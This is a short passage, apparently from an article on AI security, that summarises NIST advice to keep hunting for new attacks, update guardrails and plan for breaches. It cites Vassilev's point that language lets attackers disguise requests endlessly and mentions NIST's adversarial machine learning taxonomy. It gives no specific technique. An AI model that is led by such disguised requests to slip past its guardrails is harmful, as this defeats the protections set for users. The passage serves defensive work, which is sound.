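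NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The evidence for this advice is empirical and does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev points out that language gives attackers endless ways to disguise a request, and he cites NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which he co-authored, for the large and growing number of known attacks. The same reasoning applies to test suites, which cannot include attacks invented after they were assembled.
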